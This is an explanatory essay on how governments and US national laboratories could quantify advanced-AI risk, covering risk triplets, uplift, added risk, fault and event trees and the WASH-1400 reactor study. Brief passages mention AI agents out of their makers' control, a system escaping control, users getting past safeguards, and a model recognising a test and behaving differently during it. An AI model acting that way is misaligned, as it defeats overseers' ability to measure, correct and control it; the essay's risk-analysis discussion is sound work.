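# Quantifying the Risks of Advanced AI as a Government Role, and the Methods National Laboratories Could Use

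## What it means to quantify AI risk, and what national laboratories are

Quantifying the risk of advanced AI means producing a risk estimate, which is an estimate of how likely a defined harm is within a defined period, how large it would be, and how uncertain both figures are. "Advanced AI" here means the general-purpose models behind current chatbots and software agents, which write code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The American and British governments, among others, test what these models can do and score the results. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, have worked with risk estimates for half a century. In the United States they did much of that work at the national laboratories, the 17 research laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE).

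### Risk as three questions

The usual starting point is a definition that two risk analysts, Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, published in 1981. To describe a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer to the first question is a scenario $s$, which then gets a likelihood $p$ and a consequence $x$. The risk is the full list:

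$$R = \{(s_1, p_1, x_1),\ (s_2, p_2, x_2),\ \ldots\}$$

Reducing the list to one number, by multiplying each likelihood by its consequence and adding up the results, loses information a government would want. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $10 billion both come to an expected loss of $1 million, even though the larger loss may be a national emergency and the smaller one is a bad year for a company.

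In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to AI, describing risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of the consequences. They chose not to use the definition in the international standard ISO 31000, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", partly because that standard is about how an organisation manages its own affairs. But much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people who have nothing to do with its developer.

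The answers need not all be precise numbers. Many organisations rate likelihood and impact in words, and some attach scores to the words. Touzet and colleagues give the British government's National Risk Register as an example of an approach between words and precise numbers. It places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood against impact. Such a grid helps officials rank threats, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost, because two threats in the same square can differ a good deal.

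### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

A hazard is a source of possible harm, and a harm is the damage that occurs. A risk scenario is the chain of events that leads from the hazard, through people and other systems, to the harm. Analysts draw these chains as fault trees, which run backward from a harm to its causes, and event trees, which run forward from a first event to its outcomes. A capability is something an AI model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A dangerous capability is a hazard, so it is only the start of a risk scenario.

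In a hypothetical case, with illustrative numbers throughout, a new AI model solves 80 percent of the exercises in a test of hacking skill. Officials want to know what this means for a regional electricity operator with a million customers, and specifically for the risk that a cyberattack causes a power cut lasting more than a day.

The score doesn't measure most of the scenario. Someone has to want to attack this operator and get the model's help despite its safeguards. The attack has to get into the operator's office network and from there to the equipment that controls the supply. The operator's staff have to miss the attack or fail to stop it in time, and then take more than a day to restore the power. These factors can greatly change the risk even if the model's score stays at 80 percent. If two capable groups try each year and each attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing the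 power cut, the yearly risk is about one in 50. If one group tries every ten years, against better defences, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the yearly risk is one in 10,000, which is 200 times smaller.

A change in a model's capability score also may not produce a proportional change in risk. Doubling the score may leave the risk about the same if most attackers are stopped at the step from the office network to the control equipment and the test includes nothing like that step. But a small rise in the score could multiply the number of serious attempts if the test measures exactly the skill that most would-be attackers lack. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of likelihood and harm. They add that analyses based only on capability tend to leave out how attackers behave and the specific features of the target.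 A score can mislead even as a measure of capability, since success on one test usually depends on several skills at once.

DualChem, a real chemistry test, shows the same gap. It is a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. The company Scale AI built it with the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), keeps the existing legal definition of AI,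 so the new name does not indicate how capable a system is.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially open to misuse. Both findings are useful, and the second bears on whether safeguards would hold. Neither shows how many people would try to make a chemical weapon with a model's help, or what share of them could do the laboratory work.

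### Uplift, absolute risk and added risk

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to learn how much "uplift" a novice could get from a language model. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what they achieve without it. To measure it, researchers have some people work on a task with the model and others work on the same task with whatever they would otherwise have used, such as a search engine or a textbook, then compare the results. The DualChem percentages describe models answering questions, so they are at best indirect evidence of uplift. Methods for measuring uplift are still new. Only in late November 2026 did CAISSI release a first draft of guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

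Uplift concerns the people who use a model. For society as a whole the matching distinction is between absolute risk and added risk. Absolute risk is the chance of the harm in the world as it is, with AI in it. Added risk is how much of that chance would disappear if the AI system did not exist:

$$\text{added risk} = P(\text{harm with the AI system}) - P(\text{harm without it})$$

Suppose the electricity operator would face a 1 percent yearly chance of the long power cut if no attacker had AI, and faces 1.5 percent now. The absolute risk is 1.5 percent, and the added risk from AI is half a percentage point. An official deciding whether the operator should buy spare transformers needs to know the absolute risk, because customers lose power whether or not the attackers used AI, while an official deciding what to require of the model's developer needs to know the added risk. The added risk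 can be negative, since defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them.

The risk a model adds depends on the baseline, which could be a world without advanced AI, last year's models, or the models anyone can already download. A developer whose rivals sell something equally capable can correctly say that one more model adds almost no risk. But suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If each release were reviewed separately against the one before, every review would find a negligible change, even though the yearly risk had risen by a full percentage point. An estimate of added risk is hard to interpret without its baseline, and a public agency would probably want to use at least two, the previous generation of models and some fixed earlier date.

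### Chance and ignorance

A risk estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. One is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. Someone who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next throw. The other is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing whether the die is fair. More evidence reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

A single probability can hide which kind is at work. Suppose attacks that cause the long power cut arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of at least one in a given year is

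$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

A risk estimate has to include a statement of its uncertainty, because two analysts can reach the same estimate and still need to act differently. One analyst knows that an event occurs at a rate of one in 40 years, which gives a probability of about 2.5 percent a year. Another thinks the rate is either one in 20 years or one in 2,000 years, has no idea which, and also gets about 2.5 percent by averaging the two. For the first analyst, further study would waste money, and only better defences will help. For the second, a good experiment could move the estimate up to about 5 percent or down to 0.05 percent, so it might be worth paying for before anyone spends heavily on defences.

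With advanced AI, most of the uncertainty is of the second kind. Touzet and colleagues trace it to several sources. There is little historical data. Researchers outside the companies usually cannot examine a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Engineers build a reactor from parts whose function they understand, but AI developers train a model on data, and methods for working out what happens inside it are still limited. A model's behaviour in a laboratory is therefore an uncertain guide to how it will behave among millions of users.

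Analysts also don't know all the scenarios they should consider. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical methods assume analysts can name most of the ways a system might fail before assigning probabilities. That assumption roughly holds for a reactor, which has a fixed design and one purpose. General-purpose AI models can be used for almost any task in almost any setting, and the paper concludes that the classical methods need substantial adaptation. Of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, "what can happen?" may be the hardest to answer for AI. If analysts miss a scenario, they assign it no probability, and their estimate of the total risk is too low.

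### The harms that risk modellers concentrate on

The literature on modelling AI risk deals mostly with three groups of harm: cyberattacks; the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials; and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, cover only catastrophic misuse in the first two groups and parts of the third. They leave out many other harms, including job losses and biased decisions by algorithms. The selection is based on the size of the possible catastrophe, so it does not show which harms from AI are the most common.

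Cyberattacks, biological or nuclear attacks, and loss of control are hard to quantify for different reasons. Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can count incidents, although victims keep many of them quiet. Biological and nuclear attacks are extremely rare, and much of the information an analyst would need is secret. Cyberattacks and weapons attacks both usually involve a person who intends the harm, so the analyst has to judge what that person wants and how they would respond to a new defence. With loss of control, the uncertainty is about how the AI system itself would behave, and the record of incidents is short. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes "mounting reports" of AI agents out of their makers' control. Such incidents give an analyst a starting point, but estimating the probability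 of a catastrophe from them takes a long chain of assumptions.

### The national laboratories

The DOE's laboratories go back to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. They include Fermilab, near Chicago, which studies particle physics, and Idaho National Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear reactors. The government owns all the laboratories and hires outside organisations, under long contracts, to run all but one. The University of California, for example, runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees manage.

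The 16 contractor-run laboratories are among the institutions that US law calls federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An outside organisation runs each FFRDC to meet a government agency's long-term research need. Federal contracting rules give FFRDCs more access to sensitive government and company data than ordinary contractors get. In return, FFRDCs must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use their position to compete with private firms. The arrangement lets the government hire scientists outside civil-service pay scales and keep a team together for decades. Access to company data could matter as much for work on AI risk, since developers hold most of the evidence.

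Three of the laboratories design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico, designs the other parts, including the mechanisms that arm a weapon and those that keep it from going off by accident. Their staff therefore hold knowledge that is secret by law. AI testers need such knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, and therefore dangerous. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists, among the department's uses of AI, models that help it assess the nuclear risks of outside companies' systems. It also describes a facility at Livermore that tests AI models for weaknesses before anyone relies on them in the electricity grid.

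The laboratories also owe much of their computing power to the weapons work. After the United States halted explosive nuclear tests in 1992, they turned to simulation to judge whether ageing weapons would still work, which requires very powerful computers. In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy operated the world's three fastest supercomputers.

The laboratories gained long experience with very rare accidents from the same work, and from reactor safety studies that Sandia and Idaho carried out for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Since 1968 the standard for American nuclear weapons has required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash or a fire. These probabilities are too low to check by counting explosions, so Sandia's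 engineers have to estimate them by studying the weapon's parts. They examine how a switch behaves in a fire, which components fail together, and whether the safety devices still work after the rest of the weapon has been damaged.

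## Why a government might measure AI risk itself

The US government estimated the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion because it owned the weapons and nobody else could examine them. But private companies own the most advanced AI models. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, therefore calls managing the risks "a public problem in private hands". According to the report, private owners hold almost 94 percent of American computing power, and a handful of companies employ most of the technical experts in advanced AI. Anyone who wants a public agency to estimate the risks has to explain why the developers' own estimates would not be enough.

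### Harm to people who are not customers

If attackers used an AI model to black out the region in the hypothetical case, most of the cost would fall on the electricity operator's million customers, who have no contract with the model's developer. Economists call such a cost an externality. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a long power cut would cost the region $2 billion, and that a stronger safeguard would cost the developer $5 million a year and lower the yearly chance of the power cut by half a percentage point. The expected saving is $10 million a year, twice the cost of the safeguard, but the developer receives none of it, and a rival that skips the safeguard can charge less. Marcel2, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that companies that neglect the risk of model theft may outcompete those that guard against it.

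Developers may have even less incentive to measure risks than to protect against them. If a developer records an estimate of a 1 percent chance of disaster, that record may later become evidence in court. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised this problem and suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a remedy for it.

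Developers do have some reasons to measure risk. Several have published safety frameworks that tie test results to precautions, and a disaster would damage the reputation of whoever made the model. Egan and colleagues point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. But such damage falls on a whole industry, so each company bears only part of it. Courts could make a developer pay for the harm, but no company can pay more than it owns. The externality is a good reason to make companies measure and to distrust results that nobody has checked, but it doesn't show that a public agency has to do the measuring.

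### Secret evidence

A more specific reason for government involvement is that some of the necessary information is secret. To estimate the chance of a deliberate attack, an analyst needs to know who wants to carry one out and what they can already do, and intelligence agencies hold some of that information. For nuclear weapons, the technical knowledge is secret too. A developer whose staff have no security clearances would have to guess at these parts of the scenario.

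Developers hold evidence that the government lacks, including the models themselves and records of what people ask them to do. An agency with intelligence reports but no access to the models might estimate the risk less accurately than the developer would. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to fall short as companies have more to lose from openness. They want the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case that happens.

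Secrecy also makes an estimate harder to check, because outsiders see the result but not the reasoning. The workshop participants favoured several levels of disclosure, with general findings open to many readers and detailed scenarios reserved for trusted technical bodies. A government could also give clearances to selected people at companies or private testing firms. The argument from secrecy is probably strongest for nuclear and biological weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks, since private security firms investigate many of them.

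### One scale for several companies

Suppose one developer reports that its model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of the power cut, and another reports 0.3. The second model may be more dangerous, or the second developer may have assumed more attackers or used an older baseline. Official rules do little to make such estimates comparable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, doesn't define them. A developer can't audit its competitors, so a fair comparison needs an outsider with access to all the developers.

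Critics doubt that a government standards body is the right outsider to measure AI risk. NIST's reputation for measuring AI rests partly on its tests of face recognition, and Marcel2 argues that this experience transfers badly to language models, because a face match can be checked against the person's actual identity, while there is no correct answer to check for how persuasive a model is. The government also owned millions of labelled photographs but has no similar advantage in text. Marcel2 also cites an older NIST dataset for handwriting recognition, which took its training samples from census employees and its test samples from high-school students. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later had to remix the two to make MNIST, the version that researchers widely adopted. Marcel2 would rather see the government pay universities and companies to build tests, for instance through prizes.

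A chemical engineer who replied to Marcel2 raised the deeper problem that a language model can learn a test precise enough to serve as an engineering standard, or recognise the test and behave differently during it. The standard needs that precision so that any laboratory can repeat the test.

These objections are serious against a fixed public exam but weaker against a test whose questions stay secret. Marcel2 concedes that the face-recognition tests may have been valuable mainly because the government ran them and companies couldn't easily cheat. DualChem, which a private company built with the government's testing centre, is already close to the arrangement Marcel2 prefers.

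A government can set a common scale without adopting a single official model. The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models with different assumptions. Confidence in a result increases when the models agree, and their differences show which assumptions matter most. A public agency could get much of the benefit of a common scale by defining the harm, the period and the baseline, then letting several teams produce estimates.

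### The 2022 Act and the RAND assessment

Governments also have to divide money between AI and other dangers, such as pandemics and floods, and no developer has a reason to compare these risks. The US Congress ordered something close to this comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of December 2022, which covers events that could seriously set back civilisation across the world. The Act gave the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who had to work with the Secretary of Energy and many other officials.

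The report required by the Act must include experts' numerical estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must also include such estimates for each of the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible". Congress listed emerging technologies among the threats but did not name AI. It wanted the first report within a year and a new one every ten years.

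The Department of Homeland Security gave the analysis to a federally funded research and development centre that RAND runs for it. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), appeared about ten months after the deadline. It covers AI along with asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

For some natural hazards, the assessment gives the kind of figure Congress wanted. The yearly chance of a volcanic super-eruption is about 0.0067 percent, or roughly 0.2 percent over 30 years. An asteroid large enough to devastate a country hits about once in 100,000 years, which is a 0.03 percent chance over 30 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. Willis and colleagues give no probability of their own for an AI catastrophe and call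 its likelihood "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces are related, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes.

They give two reasons for not centring the work on probabilities. Evidence on some of the dangers is so thin that they would have low confidence in any probability, including one from structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting experts' judgements. The six dangers also come from such different processes that ranking them by probability would be more misleading than useful. They wrote instead about how each catastrophe might unfold, how good the evidence was and where someone could intervene.

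The AI chapter treats the technology mainly as an amplifier of other dangers. For example, a faulty system might falsely warn a commander of incoming enemy missiles, or a model might help someone design a pathogen. The chapter finds too little evidence that such effects would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years, and "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity in that time. It also reports surveys of AI researchers, including one from 2022 in which the median answer among 559 people was a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. It treats these surveys as a record of opinion and a reason for more research.

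Willis and colleagues' refusal to invent a number is defensible, but readers could easily misread it. The paper warns that low confidence is not the same as low probability, yet a reader who sees "no compelling evidence" may still conclude that the danger is small. The judgement also dates from 2024, two years before the Associated Press described mounting reports of AI agents out of their makers' control. Even without a published estimate, an official who spends ten times as much on pandemics as on AI has implicitly compared the two.

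Little seems to have followed from the Act. It required officials to add a plan for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the government's existing emergency plans. FEMA must also test the plan in an exercise within a year, and the Secretary must send recommendations to Congress, according to notes in the U.S. Code. There appears to be no public record of the exercise or the recommendations. FEMA has also faced staff shortages and a review by a presidential council, which delivered its final proposals in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. RAND has continued to work on the subject. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 experts considered which measures would best reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe.

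The next report under the Act is not due until about 2033. In *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke praised the assessment but wanted a new one every year or two. Ten years between reports is reasonable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI.

### The warning from Los Alamos

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), also warns that American defence planning can't keep up with the speed of AI. Planners have relied on new defences being developed about as fast as scientific progress gives adversaries new options. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century, so its planners need some idea of what science will make possible over many decades.

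To show how hard forecasting has become, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who projects the existing rate of progress forward. On the hardest proteins, the accuracy of structure prediction rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, it would have reached the level of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, in the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Generous and colleagues conclude that "we have almost no ability to forecast" breakthroughs that could harm the United States.

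A proposed "AI Factory for Defense Science" would have the national laboratories run large numbers of AI agents on a supercomputer to see whether they can find weaknesses in American defences, and new weapons, before an adversary does. The search could be worthwhile even if nearly every attempt fails, partly because each attempt would cost so little. A small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one long-shot idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. Other countries would keep their successes secret, so the absence of public discoveries is weak evidence that they have made none.

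The three researchers are proposing a large new facility for laboratories like their own, and they acknowledge that, as far as they knew in late 2025, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough able to undermine American military superiority. Still, the proposal addresses the lack of evidence that the RAND team identified. The facility would mostly help analysts learn what can happen, and would help them much less in estimating how likely an adversary is to do it. If past projections would have missed by decades, a laboratory's 30-year probability for an AI catastrophe deserves little trust. An estimate for the next year or two, which analysts revise whenever a much more capable model appears, looks more achievable.

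### Leaving the work to others

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate advanced AI reliably. They would give the main task to developers, who would each have to prove that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. To do this, a developer would present a safety case, a structured argument whose claims rest on evidence and could be shown to be false. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same rule, since a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe.

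Developers' safety cases would not fully replace public measurement. Bengio and colleagues also want governments to set the risk thresholds, employ experts to assess the safety cases, run independent evaluations and hold developers liable for false claims. An agency that could not estimate a risk itself would struggle to tell a good safety case from a bad one. A safety case also covers only one developer's systems, while the electricity operator faces the combined risk from every model an attacker can get. No single developer is responsible for estimating that combined risk.

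Insurers are another candidate. Workshop participants mentioned them along with Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation that grew out of fire insurance. An insurer has a direct reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money if its estimate is too low. But insurers work best with a long record of losses, and they care about harm only up to the limit of the policy. After the September 2001 attacks, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed to share the largest losses. Insurers would probably have the same difficulty with AI catastrophes.

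Private evaluators could hire faster than a government and could test models from several companies, but they may have a conflict of interest if developers pay them. The workshop participants thought that no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it, and some suggested choosing auditors from a pool. They also wanted a neutral body to collect incident reports, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share information with their regulator. NASA is a government agency, but it cannot punish airlines. A national laboratory could be in a similar position with AI developers, as long as it did not also enforce the rules.

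An agency that answers to Congress rather than the president could do this work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, assess catastrophic risks from AI.

### The danger of an official number

An official estimate can do damage if people trust it too much. Participants in the workshop worried that a very detailed risk model built on poor data would look accurate even though its result depended heavily on a few weak assumptions. If a government then published an estimate of "0.4 percent", people could keep using the figure in speeches and budgets after they had forgotten its uncertainty range.

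Politicians may also want a particular answer. Jackson and colleagues discuss the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent modelling teams and reaches its conclusions by consensus. Governments that prefer low estimates can therefore press for them, and the panel's reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. With AI, a government that wants its companies to lead the world may prefer a low estimate of the risk, while a security agency that wants a larger budget may prefer a high one. An office inside a government department, such as the AI testing centre at NIST, would be directly exposed to this pressure. Pielke credits the quality of the RAND assessment partly to its distance from political appointees, and contrasts it with the National Climate Assessment, which the White House organised.

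Officials would still face the pressure if they published no numbers, since they can also soften a word such as "likely", and outsiders would find that change harder to detect. If officials publish a range with its assumptions, critics can at least recalculate it.

### Which decisions need how much precision

Some decisions require very little precision. An agency choosing what to study next mainly needs to know which uncertain step in the scenario most affects the result. An agency choosing between safeguards needs to know how they rank. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about the yearly damage and still agree that one safeguard is better than another.

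Emergency planning depends more on what the harm would look like than on its exact probability. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three scenarios without assigning probabilities: a system that escapes control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It recommends, among other measures, a staffed hotline, regular drills and government auditors inside AI companies. An agency could begin all three with only a judgement that the scenarios were plausible. Willis and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they list response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI on the grounds that the possible routes and outcomes are too uncertain.

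To rank AI against other dangers, officials need to know the probability of a catastrophe to at least a rough order of magnitude. If the estimate for an AI catastrophe over 30 years ranged from 0.01 to 10 percent, they couldn't tell whether it was more or less likely than a super-eruption, which has a 0.2 percent probability over the same period.

For a decision about cost, the necessary precision depends on how close the case is. Suppose spare transformers would cost the electricity operator $4 million a year and prevent half of all long power cuts, each of which costs the region $2 billion. The purchase breaks even when the yearly chance $p$ of such a cut satisfies

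$$0.5 \times p \times \$2\ \text{billion} = \$4\ \text{million}, \qquad p = 0.4\ \text{percent}$$

An estimate of 1 to 3 percent, though very imprecise, is enough to justify buying, while a narrower estimate of 0.2 to 0.6 percent leaves the decision open.

Stopping the release of a model is the most demanding case, because the developer stands to lose a great deal and will contest the risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such decisions may need cautious assumptions and an upper bound on the risk. Many current methods probably give something closer to a lower bound, because they miss some scenarios. A government has grounds to act if a sound lower bound is above the level of risk it will tolerate, but a model with a lower bound below that level may still be too dangerous to release.

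## Mapping the routes from an AI system to harm

To turn a capability test into a risk estimate, an analyst has to lay out everything else that would have to happen before anyone was harmed. Safety engineers do this with event trees and fault trees, which the US Defense Department and NASA developed in the 1960s and reactor engineers adopted in the 1970s.

### How to build the trees

An event tree runs forward in time from one event. The analyst lists in order the barriers that could keep that event from causing harm, and splits the path in two at each barrier, with one branch if it holds and one if it fails. Every path ends in an outcome, and the analyst calculates how often it occurs by multiplying the frequency of the first event by the probability of each branch along the path.

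In the hypothetical attack on the electricity operator, the first event is an attempt by a capable group. Three branches follow, for entry, spread and disruption:

| Step | What has to happen | Outcome if it does not happen | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A capable group decides to attack this operator | No attack | More groups become capable, and each can try more often |
| Entry | The group gets into the office network | A failed attempt | Attackers write better deceptive emails and find software flaws; defenders find the flaws too |
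| Spread | The group reaches the equipment that controls the supply | Stolen or locked office files | Attackers find their way through unfamiliar systems faster |
| Disruption | The group cuts the power, and staff need more than a day to restore it | A short power cut, or none | Attackers learn to use specialised equipment; staff diagnose the fault sooner |

The yearly frequency $f$ of the long power cut is then

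$$f_{\text{cut}} = f_{\text{attempt}} \times P(\text{entry} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{spread} \mid \text{entry}) \times P(\text{disruption} \mid \text{spread})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability applies only to attacks that have already got through the earlier steps, and those are likely to come from the more skilful groups. An analyst who used the average attacker's success rate at every step would probably underestimate the overall probability.

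Real attacks have followed this path. In December 2015, attackers entered the office networks of Ukrainian electricity companies through deceptive emails, reached the control systems and cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply by hand within hours, so the attack belongs on the branch of this tree that ends in a short power cut.

The event tree shows which barriers have to fail but not how they might fail. To work that out, the analyst draws a fault tree, starting with a failure such as "the attackers enter the office network" and working backward. The analyst lists the immediate causes, then the causes of each cause, and stops at events for which there are data or an expert can give a sensible opinion.

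Logic gates join the causes. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. The attackers could enter with an employee's login, through an unrepaired flaw in a server, or through a supplier's connection. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur. To use an employee's login, the attackers might need both the password and a way past a second check, such as a code sent to the employee's phone. For two independent causes $A$ and $B$, the rules are

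$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - (1 - P(A))(1 - P(B))$$

Suppose fluid can flow through either of two open valves, and stops only if both close by mistake. If each has a one-in-100 chance of closing (an illustrative figure) and they fail independently, the chance of losing the flow is one in 10,000. But if a single electrical fault would close both, the chance of losing the flow is at least the chance of that fault, which could be far above one in 10,000. Engineers call this a common cause failure. The electricity operator has the same problem if one administrator's password gives access to both the office network and the control equipment.

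A finished fault tree is useful even without probabilities. It shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the failure. If a set contains only one cause, that cause can produce the failure by itself, and the operator can fix this weakness without waiting for a risk estimate.

Trees also simplify, because a gate has only two states, while a valve can leak and a fire can be small or large. A real plant has so many parts that there may be billions of possible sequences, so analysts always work on a selection.

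### The Reactor Safety Study

The US government first used the trees on a large scale to estimate the risk from nuclear power. A 1957 study had put an upper limit on the damage from a large reactor accident, but nobody at the time thought they could estimate its probability. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a new attempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the work in January 1975 and released the *Reactor Safety Study* that year. The study, often called WASH-1400 after its report number, took three years, about $4 million and 60 people, some of them from the national laboratories.

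Rasmussen's team could not count accidents, because American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. So they drew event trees that began with failures such as a broken cooling pipe, and fault trees for each safety system that would then have to fail for an accident to happen. The fault trees broke each system's failure down into failures of pumps and valves and mistakes by operators. The team had records for many of these, though often from other industries.

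The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, or a one-in-200 chance each year with 100 reactors. They said the probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. The executive summary compared reactors with other dangers. It put the chance of an accident at one of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite.

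Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Two of its seven members came from national laboratories. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the tree method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more, but they were much more critical of the numbers. They found that Rasmussen's team had dealt poorly with common cause failures, which made the risk look too low, and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made it look too high. They could not tell which error was larger, but they were certain that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. They also found Rasmussen's report almost impossible to check, because readers couldn't follow a calculation from beginning to end.

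The electricity industry's research institute disputed part of this, concluding that the uncertainty was perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so, according to *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981).

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the review. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision, and they had to attach the critical review to any copies they sent out. The commission still supported wider use of the method, but one senior official later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", according to a short NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

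Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this finding.

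The accident is weaker evidence about the headline estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years, so that rate implied a 2 percent chance of at least one melt. At the top of the team's uncertainty range, one in 4,000, the chance was nearly 10 percent. One accident cannot settle which rate is right, but it fits the higher one better. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study's probability for a release of that kind, but this is a weaker test because little radioactivity escaped.

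The map of accident routes therefore held up better than the total did. It was also useful before the accident. While building the trees, the team found that a problem with a check valve, which should let water flow only one way, was the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one of the two main reactor types. The affected plants had dealt with the problem by the time of the Lewis review. An agency that maps AI risks could likewise reasonably hope to find weak barriers first and produce a trustworthy total much later, if at all.

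### When the cause is a person who adapts

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their estimate, but an analyst of AI misuse has to account for attackers, who can choose the worst moment to act, unlike a valve that sticks.

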